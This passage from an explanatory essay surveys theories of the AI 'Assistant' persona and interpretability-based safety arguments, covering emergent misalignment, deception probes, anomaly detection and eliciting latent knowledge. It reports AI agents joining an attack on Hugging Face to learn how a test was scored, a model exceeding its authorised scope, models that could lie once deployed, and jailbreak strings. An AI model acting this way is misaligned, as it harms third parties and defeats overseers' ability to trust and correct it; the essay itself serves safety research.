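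The reply is convincing about this experiment, but the reader was right that predictions made in advance would be better evidence. The formula also predicts the size of an effect poorly. With the numbers above, a few more examples would bring the probability of the malicious programmer close to 1, yet after 6,000 examples the real model still answered most questions harmlessly.

*Story Imprinting* (2026), which appeared seven months after the essay, is closer to the kind of test the reader wanted. It trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, which gave no direct evidence about the Assistant. The characters' traits and behaviour could still transfer to the Assistant, which suggests that the models represent the characters and the Assistant in overlapping ways.

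### Behaviour and internal activity

Some of the evidence comes from odd remarks. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

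Marks and colleagues doubt that post-training rewarded such remarks, and think the network produced them because it models the Assistant on people. The remark about ancestors is weak evidence, since almost everyone who writes about human evolution says "our", and a network with no stable character would learn to do the same. The panic is stronger evidence because it coincided with a change in how well the model reasoned.

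A persona can come from human writing without resembling any human, because the available characters also include fictional machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

Evidence from inside the networks is stronger. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature is active both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about characters who face one. Other features are active in text where people flatter or keep secrets, and strengthening them makes the Assistant do the same. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and became more active after training that caused emergent misalignment. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened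 the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. This is probably the best result for the theory, because it links the effect of the new training to a representation of character in ordinary text and tests that link by intervention.

Christina Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant with other characters that models can play and found a direction in the activations, the Assistant axis, with the Assistant at one end, near helpful human professionals. The axis also exists before post-training, when it seems to represent human characters of that type. Anthropic's *assistant axis* reports a test on 1,100 attempts, across 44 categories of harm, to make models break their rules by taking on a harmful persona. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses.

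*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes for emotion work equally well on models before and after post-training, which supports the claim that post-training reuses existing representations. Probe results alone don't show that the Assistant's replies depend on those representations.

Post-training does create some new features, such as ones for refusing requests. In one comparison, they made up under 1% of the total, though a small share of features can have a large effect on behaviour. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, the published evidence overstates how much of the Assistant comes from earlier characters.

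### What might lie behind the character

A popular cartoon shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiling mask. The mask stands for the Assistant and the monster for the network. In the version that Marks and colleagues discuss, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those aims. The network in this version resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's actress, except that it need not have a human mind.

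At the opposite extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation of the Assistant. Any goals belong to the character, and the network has none of its own that would lead it to interfere. Marks and colleagues do not know which view is closer to the truth.

They also describe an intermediate possibility, which they call a router. If developers train an assistant to keep users talking, the network might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch personas when the estimate gets too high. None of the personas would want to prolong the conversation, but the system as a whole would act as if it did, and someone who understood every persona would still miss this.

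One of the researchers' own experiments shows that post-training can affect more than what the Assistant says. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then set a probability problem if it lands heads or ask for a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred as the Assistant, while the same network before post-training typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

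A network that only predicted the user's words should not have favored either outcome of the coin flip. The result is therefore evidence against the strictest version of the operating-system picture. It doesn't establish that there is an alien agent behind the Assistant character, because the Assistant's preferences may have influenced the network's predictions about other people.

*Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* proposes that a language model is a pile of masks with nobody underneath. One commenter responded by imagining an agent whose only goal is to make balls move according to the laws of physics. Someone could arrange the balls so that together they simulated a creature that wanted ice cream. The creature's goal would be quite different from the agent's, and both goals would be real.

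Another commenter pointed out that "goal" has two meanings. A network has the goal of predicting text in the behavioural sense if it reliably predicts text. It has a goal in the mechanistic sense only if it represents a desired state, compares this with its situation and acts on the difference. The frightening version of the shoggoth requires a goal in the mechanistic sense. Good prediction is not evidence of such a goal, so researchers would have to look for it inside the network.

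Marks and colleagues expect most goal-directed behaviour to come from personas, because pre-training already gives the network machinery for portraying people who pursue goals, and adapting this machinery is probably easier than building something new. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But AlphaZero became a formidable player through reinforcement learning alone, without any human character to adapt. The argument could weaken as developers train assistants with more reinforcement learning, although Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025.

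A commenter on the essay suggested that heavy training might instead distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled any character in human writing. The forelimb comparison allows for this, since it is hard to tell from a flipper how the animal's ancestors walked.

### A character on Marr's levels

A description such as "honest, patient and unwilling to help with weapons" lets us predict how an assistant will reply to many messages without referring to layers, tokens or any procedure. It is therefore mostly a computational-level description, in which a few words summarize an enormous table of inputs and outputs. It also gives something like Marr's reason for the function, which is that a reply is appropriate because such a character would say it.

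Whether a psychological word such as "lying" applies can depend on which character the network is portraying. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be generally knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could portray an Alice who knows the results and lies about them, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user might get the same answer either way.

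Calling the answer a lie is therefore a claim about the algorithm, namely that the system represents the true answer and gives a different one. Calling a state "panic" is also a claim about the algorithm if the word refers to a state that makes the reasoning worse. The features for flattery and toxic characters are evidence that some traits have counterparts at the algorithmic level. But researchers have to establish this separately for each trait, and a trait's representation is only part of the procedure that turns a message into a reply.

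A chat assistant's human-like character can differ greatly from the procedure its network runs. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, as such a character would, but the network did not compute the sum that way.

A character might instead belong to a level that Marr did not name. In 1982, the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a "knowledge level", at which we describe a system by its goals and knowledge and assume that it will choose actions that serve those goals. Many cognitive scientists consider this much the same as Marr's top level. The knowledge level also leaves out much of a character, since panicking over a video game is not a rational way to pursue any goal.

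A separate level for personality would be useful if the same traits predicted behaviour across networks with very different algorithms. So far, it is simpler to treat a character as a summary of the function the network computes, and words like "lying" as hypotheses about its algorithm that need their own tests.

### Predicting an assistant as people predict one another

If an assistant behaves like a person of a certain character, people can predict it using their ordinary understanding of one another. Marks and colleagues recommend asking what sort of person would give a reply before rewarding that reply in training. For example, to keep an assistant's instructions confidential, they advise training it to say that it cannot disclose them. Training it to deny having any instructions would hide them equally well, but would also favour a character who lies.

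They also expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from drives nobody could have imagined. This would give safety researchers a manageable list of things to look for.

The argument depends on human-like generalisation. The assistant must act approximately as a person of the same character would, even in situations that developers have not tested, including when it is under pressure, when breaking a rule would help it finish a task, and after further training.

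Emergent misalignment is evidence for this premise, since narrow training changed the model's behaviour in ways that make sense for a person. It is also a warning, because a few thousand examples were enough to turn a helpful character into a sometimes hostile one. A developer who knew only the old character could not have predicted the new one's answers without knowing about the extra training and guessing correctly what it implied.

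Adversarial text is evidence against the premise. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, but reading such a string would not make a person abandon their principles. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings disrupt the network's portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting a novelist drunk might change how a character behaves. They explain some strange mistakes in a similar way. For example, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself.

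They may be right that the character is intact in such cases and the portrayal is bad. But a safety argument has to cover whatever the whole system does, and understanding the Assistant's character does not help predict failures in the network that portrays it. The explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a bad portrayal of a human-like character.

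In 2026, agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how a test was being scored. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A conscientious professional would not break into another company to learn how a test is marked. But people sometimes cheat when a result matters enough, so the attack weakens the case for predicting agents' behaviour from the polite character they show in conversation more than it weakens the case that they resemble people.

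Behaviour that people predict correctly may still be unwelcome. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, along with values that developers never intended. Human behaviour also offers no guide to some situations, because no person has ever worked alongside thousands of copies of themselves or had an employer rewrite their preferences overnight. Marks and colleagues suggest writing stories about AIs that handle such situations well and adding them to the training data. That could help, but the Assistant would then behave like a character invented for the purpose, with whom people have no everyday experience.

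### Rejecting dangerous actions without human motives

Carlsmith argues that safety does not have to depend on the resemblance. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, published in November 2025, he calls a motive human-like if it uses human concepts, even if no human has that motive. By this definition, an AI that wanted only paperclips would have a human-like motive if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do.

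In his response to Yudkowsky and Soares, he shares their fear of alien drives in a system that forcefully pursues long-term goals. But he thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses "rogue" actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. An AI could refuse such an action because of what the action is, just as an honest person doesn't calculate a lie's effect on the total number of lies in the world before refusing to tell it.

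Carlsmith illustrates the point with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty in every training case but differs from it in some unusual ones. An AI committed to schmonesty would have a slightly alien motive, but it would still be safe if the two concepts also agreed in the dangerous situations it actually met. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about far-fetched cases and be equally trustworthy at work. Image classifiers use patterns that people cannot see, yet they label most new photographs correctly.

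In Marr's terms, Carlsmith cares about the computational level. He is concerned with the behaviour of the whole system, and says explicitly that it isn't enough to show that an AI's internal heuristics work differently from a person's. The behaviour doesn't have to match a person's either, so an AI that behaved oddly but harmlessly would meet his standard. If C is the set of catastrophic actions, safety requires only that f(x), the system's action in situation x, is not in C for any situation it will really face.

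One common reply, which applies Doomimir's point about searching through many plans, is that strong optimisation will find the gaps in any such refusal. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, because blocking one bad plan leads the search to a similar, unblocked plan.

Carlsmith accepts that the problem is real, and notes that it would also affect an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty, since there may be ways to seize power without lying. He proposes reducing the number of rogue plans that could work by restricting what the AI can do and avoiding open-ended, long-term goals where possible. This is reasonable for systems that people can still contain, but it becomes much less reliable if the AI can think of plans that its developers have not.

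A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised a different concern, that current training might produce rules that constrain an AI's planning from outside, so that the planning keeps working against them. The commenter would prefer an AI whose main goal was to keep people in control, since its planning would then support the rules. Carlsmith's approach needs refusals strong enough to hold up against the AI's planning, but not so strong that the AI becomes useless.

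*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* makes a related objection to relying on the Assistant's character. It argues that a persona will not grow into a superintelligence with the values that human values would converge on, and that even a small difference would be fatal. This argument is about superintelligence, whereas Carlsmith is most hopeful about less powerful systems that could help with safety research. He too considers it extremely dangerous to depend on superhuman AIs with alien drives, and wants researchers to find an alternative before anyone has to rely on them.

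When he wrote the essay, Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a really strange goal. Most known misbehaviour served goals that people could recognise, such as completing a task. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack fits that description and shows that an easily understood motive can still lead to a real attack.

Carlsmith does think that alien motives make an AI harder to predict in new situations. If a model's "honesty" might really be schmonesty, its developers need to find out where the two concepts differ, and they are unlikely to learn this from ordinary conversations.

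## Safety arguments that need only an accurate account of the algorithm

A developer who suspects that a model's "honesty" is really schmonesty could look for the difference inside the network. That would be the start of an interpretability-based safety argument, one that concludes that a system will or will not behave dangerously and has a finding about its internals among the premises. Such arguments have this form:

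finding: the network works in way W

bridging premise: any system that works in way W behaves in way B on every input in a set E

conclusion: the network behaves in way B on every input in E

The argument is useful when E includes inputs that nobody has tested. In the example of the inspector who opened the broken cash register, the finding is that the register has three number wheels, and the bridging premise is that three wheels can't show a total above 999.

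That argument requires a description of the wheels that is true, checkable and complete enough, because a fourth wheel hidden behind a panel would invalidate the conclusion. The register doesn't have to add the way an accountant does. Some safety arguments do need a resemblance to people, such as those that rely on probes for deception, but many would work equally well for an algorithm that no person has ever used.

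### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In the strictest arguments of this kind, the bridging premise is a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

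The networks all use much the same method. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so for the input 31, 30, 30, 30, the 31 gets about 53% of the attention. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. A person looking for the largest number would probably go through the list and remember the largest so far. The network's algorithm is alien by comparison, but it is easy to understand.

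Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. The obvious way is to run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the input list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64, so there are about 10³⁶ possible lists of 20 numbers.

Knowing how the network works allows a shorter proof. Attention takes a weighted average of what each number contributes. If the network is right when the other numbers are all 5s, and right when they are all 20s, it is also right when they are a mixture of 5s and 20s. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the list and one other. This takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. The running time grows with the square of the list's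 length, so lists of 20 numbers would take about 25 times as long as lists of four.

Still shorter proofs use more of the account. The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size, so a proof can treat all the much smaller numbers as a group and assume that the input contains the most damaging one. One such proof takes about two million operations but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. The network's actual accuracy is unchanged, but the guarantee is weaker because the account is only approximately true, and the proof has to assume the worst wherever the account leaves something out.

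The guarantee therefore also measures how good the account is. The networks whose attention followed size more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations produced by any technique. Slides from a talk at the Topos Institute (2024) list the networks that learned to multiply group elements as one application, which is a good choice because those networks have many rival explanations.

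Guaranteeing 95% average accuracy falls far short of guaranteeing safety, because the other 5% of cases could include a catastrophe. Gross and colleagues' framework works with any exactly defined measure of performance, so it could in principle rule out a particular kind of failure. But while "the largest of four numbers" is easy to define, nobody has an exact definition of manipulating a user.

### Assuming the worst

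Even in these small networks, worst-case assumptions greatly overstated the error. The calculation that sets attention multiplies several grids of numbers, each with a small part that Gross and colleagues could not explain. According to the Topos Institute slides, the true combined error was about 1.8, but assuming the worst at every multiplication gave a bound of about 97. In *Guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Gross calls the unstructured noise in these unexplained parts the remaining bottleneck.

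A simpler case shows why the gap is so large. If a calculation contains 100 independent errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the size of their total is typically about 10, because most of them cancel. A proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for a total as large as 100.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose giving up certainty and estimating the result. Unless there is evidence that two quantities X and Y are related, their default is

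E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],

where E means the average. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* gives an elementary example. Half of all whole numbers are even and a third are multiples of three, so about a sixth should be both. In this case the estimate is exactly right, but in general further evidence can overturn it.

Researchers who study circuits already reason like this. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses curve detectors in image networks as an example. To prove that an early curve detector activates a later one, researchers would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere that cancels its effect. In practice, they assume there isn't one unless they find it. This assumption is sensible when errors arise by accident, but much less safe when something is searching for the exceptions, as the attacker did against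 KataGo.

### When no short explanation exists

All the shorter proofs depend on the network having a simple method. If it had instead learned 16.8 million unrelated answers, a table of them would take about 100 million bits to write down. Most tables of that size can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. Any proof about such a network would have to check the answers more or less one by one.

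Gross and colleagues' networks are too small to hold such a table, since each has only 8,320 weights. Those weights are a true and complete description of the network, but someone could read them all in a day and still not know what it does. A description is legible only if it is also short enough, or well enough organised, for people to follow. This is true whether or not the algorithm is human-like, so an alien method that fits in a few lines of trigonometry is easier to understand than a million familiar rules of thumb and their exceptions.

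Large networks probably contain both regular algorithms and heuristics, as the mixture of helix and heuristics in two-digit addition suggests. People can therefore follow more of a safety argument when more of the relevant behaviour comes from the regular algorithms.

### Listing every feature

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes the more ambitious goal of being able to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing can't do this, because the claim is about the worst case on unfamiliar inputs. But if researchers had a complete list of a network's features, they could go through it and in some sense cover all of the network's behaviour. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says it has a significant chance of not working.

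Listing a network's features is attractive because there are far fewer features than situations. If 100 features can each be on or off, they can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, but the list has only 100 entries. The main technical obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. Researchers have to separate these patterns before they can list the features.

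A list of features can be too long for a person to check. The replacement model that Anthropic built for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Someone who judged one feature a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to finish. Olah hopes that features come in families, as curve detectors do, with one member for each orientation. He compares this to a large database, which people can understand through its structure without reading every entry. Some language models have units for "token X in language Y", which looks like another family.

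Families would help with an alien algorithm if it is orderly, but not if it is a mass of special cases that each need a separate explanation. The modular addition network is orderly in this sense, because understanding how it uses one frequency is enough to understand how it uses the others.

To turn the list into a safety argument, researchers also need a premise such as that the network can't do something harmful unless a recognisably dangerous feature is active. That premise may be false, because an agent could leak a password using one feature for the password, another for an email address and a third for sending messages, all of which it needs for ordinary work. Researchers would also have to examine the circuits that combine features, and 30 million features can form about 450 trillion pairs. The list also has to be complete, but Haiku's replacement model was only an approximation.

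AI systems could do the reading instead of people. Olah thinks this may be necessary, but he worries about whether anyone should trust those systems. Gross sees formal proof as an answer to this worry. An untrusted system could find the explanation and write the proof, and a simple program could then check every step, even if the explanation were far too long for a person to read. People would still need to understand the theorem and trust the checking program. So far, the noise problem has prevented useful theorems about large networks.

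### The same output for a different reason

In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers try to tell whether a network has produced an output in its usual way, without having to work out everything the network might do. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show over the next hour. The AI may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will replace it with a fake.

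Researchers would begin with many cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. They would find an explanation of how the network predicts that picture, then check whether it applies in each new case. Normally, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off one stable object. If a thief swaps the diamond between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but that explanation no longer applies.

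This method looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A network might process a strange input normally, or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. The Alignment Research Center hopes the method will also catch a model that answers honestly during training to survive and then lies once it is in use, because the lies would come from a different mechanism.

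This proposal requires the least human understanding of any of these. A computer could find the explanation, store it and compare new cases with it without anyone reading it, so the algorithm need not be human-like or even legible. But the training cases must not already contain the problem the detector is meant to catch. If a model agreed with users during training mainly to flatter them, the detector would treat flattery as the model's normal reason for agreeing and would not flag it.

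The proposed test allows for several normal reasons. Suppose that reasons 1, 2 and 3 account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the training cases in which the diamond looks safe. The researchers don't know which reasons are good, but they are confident that tampering accounts for at most a fraction ε of the cases, here 1%. A set S of reasons is plausibly good if it covers at least the rest:

sum of the shares of the reasons in S ≥ 1 − ε.

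Reasons 1 and 2 together cover 99.5%, which is above the 99% threshold, so reason 3 could be tampering, and the detector flags any new case that depends on it. Removing either reason 1 or reason 2 drops the total below 99%, so the detector passes cases that depend only on those two.

The strangeness of the reasons doesn't affect the test, but their number matters a great deal. If the network had 100 reasons, each with a 1% share, any one of them could be tampering, so the detector would flag everything. The Alignment Research Center, which gives a more extreme example with a billion reasons, thinks such false alarms can be managed by making ε smaller or by having the AI choose plans that succeed for the usual mixture of reasons. But for a network with very many special cases, a small enough ε would require almost perfectly clean training data.

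The Alignment Research Center is more concerned about good outputs produced in new ways. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever new defence against a thief would also be an abnormal reason for the diamond to look safe. One possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence succeeds, both sensors give their normal readings because the diamond is safe, whereas a thief who tampers has to fool each one separately. In principle, a detector could look for where the causes of the two readings meet, but the researchers had put this idea aside until they had a better definition of an explanation.

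The experiments so far use simpler detectors. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* explains that the models always answer "Bob" prompts with the same unreliable method, which is sometimes right, and answer "Alice" prompts as accurately as they can. A detector that used the models' internal activity scored an untruthful answer as more suspicious than a truthful one 94% of the time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a larger test from 2025, found that detectors worked very well on some tasks but that every detector had limits.

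These detectors flag unusual activity but do not test whether an explanation still applies, so they only roughly implement the proposal. Bob is also an easy case in one respect, because researchers deliberately installed two distinct mechanisms. A network that shifts gradually between many heuristics may have no clear boundary between them.

### The alien computer

Finding the explanation may be the hardest part. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Koan divining alien datastructures from RAM activations*, imagines an investigator who finds a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation and can observe only its memory. He illustrates the difficulty with an investigator who has never heard of hash tables and is watching a computer that uses one. A hash table stores each item at a location calculated from the item itself, so a program can find it again without searching. In memory, the items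 appear to be scattered at random. Their locations differ from one run to the next, and collisions occur in different places for different data. An expert might recognise the pattern, but this investigator doesn't know what to look for.

His advice is to spend less time examining the computer's memory and more time trying to make a computer do something useful. Someone who does this long enough will probably need a hash table and invent one. Similarly, someone who has learned addition knows much of what happens in a calculator without opening it. This is close to Marr's advice to begin with the theory of the task. For minds, he recommends studying human thinking from the inside, in the hope of finding principles that also apply to AI. This works only if human and artificial minds share those principles, so the argument again depends on AI resembling people.

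He also denies that good prediction amounts to understanding. A person who understands hash tables can build one from scratch, use the idea elsewhere and explain it in a few paragraphs. Safety arguments don't always require that much. A proof checker or an anomaly detector needs only an accurate account of the algorithm, even one that nobody could teach.

Vaintrob, in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, replies that physics is massively alien and people have already reverse-engineered it. Waves, particles, space and time all turned out to be unlike what anyone had imagined. He argues that most of the progress came from measurement and patient tinkering with ideas that were partly wrong. From 1900 to 1925, physicists worked with an early quantum theory that everyone admitted did not make sense, and Heisenberg's better theory grew out of its tables of numbers. Physicists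 can also reach the same theory by very different routes, so they don't need to start with the right concept.

Commenters on Vaintrob's essay suggested that physics is an easy case because physicists have almost unlimited data and can check a theory quickly. Someone replied that both are even more true of neural networks. Another commenter thought the important difference was that physical systems can be understood by combining accounts of their parts, an approach that often fails in biology and economics.

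The last point is the strongest objection to the comparison. The laws of physics are alien, but a few equations cover an enormous range of cases. Nobody knows whether the important parts of a large network follow such laws. The successes with small networks give each side some support. Nanda and colleagues discovered the modular addition algorithm by noticing patterns in activations, as Vaintrob would expect. But they recognised the patterns because they already knew trigonometry, so they were not in the position of someone who has never heard of a hash table.

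### How much reliability to expect

Neel Nanda, who led that work and now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has since become more pessimistic. He used to accept a popular argument that safety must depend on looking inside an AI, because a deceptive AI could produce whatever output its developers want to see, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. He wrote his 2025 reply to this argument after reading an essay by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, although he notes that the essay does not go as far as calling interpretability the only reliable path.

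Nanda, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, objects that this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than tests of behaviour. Superposition and errors in current tools also prevent confident conclusions, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Proving that something is absent is especially hard, because researchers who find no deceptive circuit may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the network or 99.99% to rule one out. Nanda defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any current approach will achieve this for superintelligent systems, though he allows that large numbers of AI researchers might find a way.

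A commenter proposed discarding whatever part of a model remains unexplained. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part. Another commenter answered that existing explanations account for about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they are meant to explain. The proposal is sound in principle, but a model rebuilt from such incomplete explanations would be of little use.

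Nanda still wants to use interpretability alongside other safeguards, such as reading a model's chain of thought. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous actions will get past both, but if they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. Evidence from a network's internals is valuable because it may fail in different cases from evidence about its behaviour.

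His argument is strongest against the hope of listing every feature, which requires nearly complete understanding. It has less force against a proof, because gaps in the explanation only weaken the guarantee, though for a large network the guarantee may be too weak to use. An anomaly detector needs an explanation of only one behaviour at a time, but a missed mechanism could still let a bad output pass as normal.

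The field has moved in the direction he recommends. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. That December, Nanda (2025) announced in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to methods it can test on current models. He cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being evaluated, where adding a pattern to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. At the start of 2026, proofs of the kind Gross and colleagues developed were still confined to small networks, and researchers still had no complete list of a large model's features. Later in 2026, Pachocki expressed much the same view as Nanda.

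## Safety arguments that need the network to use human concepts

Many of the methods that researchers can already try on large models start from a human concept. Researchers ask whether a model is lying, has a hidden goal or recognises a test, and look for internal activity that represents the answer. Safety arguments built on such findings have the same form as the argument about the cash register but need a more demanding bridging premise. For example, if researchers see that a pattern for lying is inactive and conclude that the model is not lying, they are assuming that the network represents lying, or something close enough to it, in a form they can find. They are also assuming that the network cannot lie without activating that representation.

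These assumptions are about what the network represents, not the steps it computes. A network could compose a lie by a procedure no human liar has ever used, and the argument would still work as long as the network represented which of its statements were false. The assumptions also matter more for ruling out danger than for finding it. If suppressing a pattern makes a model stop lying, researchers have learned something useful even if the pattern only roughly matches the human concept. But finding the pattern inactive should reassure them only if it is active during every kind of lie the model can tell.

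### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the example of the diamond in the vault, which the Alignment Research Center later reused for anomaly detection. In their version, the network that predicts the camera footage is called the predictor, and its input also includes a proposed sequence of actions by the vault's security system. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and the security system searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the video, and a fake diamond can get the same rating as the real one.

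The predictor has to account for tampering with a camera to predict what the camera will show afterward. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can answer reliably only for situations they understand, so the training set consists of simple cases.

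At least two reporters would do equally well on D. The direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the diamond's location into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. On simple cases people's beliefs are correct, so

translator(x) = simulator(x) for every x in D.

The two reporters give different answers only when a plan would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and are fooled by a fake in 50 of them. The simulator's answers match all 10,000 labels, while the translator's match only 9,950, so training favours the simulator.

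An honest reporter is possible even if the predictor doesn't use exactly the human concept. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor represents what is at each point in space. The translator can find the diamond's location and report which of the person's categories it falls under. If the predictor's concepts had no simple conversion to human ones, the translator might be far more complicated than the simulator, and training might never find it. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the two sets of concepts "ontology identification".

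Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, and reject a training method if they can describe one plausible network on which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that training on easy questions can produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. The diamond example is also easier in one respect than cases of deception or hidden goals, where people have to decide what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. Christiano and colleagues point out that the diamond's location is a fact about the outside world, which people can discuss without settling those questions.

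### Why a network might share human concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect the conversion to be simple. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who developed it from about 2020, argues that the world itself favours certain concepts. For example, a box of gas may contain 10²³ molecules, but its effect on distant objects depends on little more than a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Let X be the complete state of the gas, Y something far away, and S(X) the short summary. Then

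P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | S(X)),

so once a predictor has the summary, the remaining details hardly help.

A system with limited capacity that has to predict Y would benefit from learning the summary S(X). Wentworth hypothesizes that many everyday human concepts, such as trees and cars, are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and trained networks will learn roughly the same ones. The concept of a diamond is a good candidate because tracking one solid object takes far less capacity than tracking all its atoms. If the hypothesis is right, the predictor probably has something close to the human concept of a diamond.

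Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this work in 2023 and argued that the existing theorems did not establish its central claims, including that different systems would converge on the same abstractions. Researchers have measured partial convergence between networks, but this does not show that people share the same abstractions. The best summary also depends on what one wants to predict. Someone cooking pasta needs to know whether the water is boiling, while a chemist may need to know what is dissolved in it. Image networks trained only to predict labels learned useful patterns that people can't see.

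The hypothesis is also more convincing for diamonds than for deception. Whether a literally true but misleading answer counts as deception depends partly on social convention, which physics does little to determine. A language model could still learn the concept from the many examples of lying in human writing. But a model that can recognise a lie in a story might not represent its own false statements in the same way, so researchers have to test that separately.

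### Probes for lying

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. The probe flags text when a weighted sum of the model's activations passes a threshold. They trained the probe on factual statements, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They then tested it on other kinds of deception, such as role-play in which a character has a reason to mislead someone. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers when they set the threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary conversations.

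Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. When they corrected it, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe may still be useful, but it would be hard to rely on. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, it would catch about 73 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

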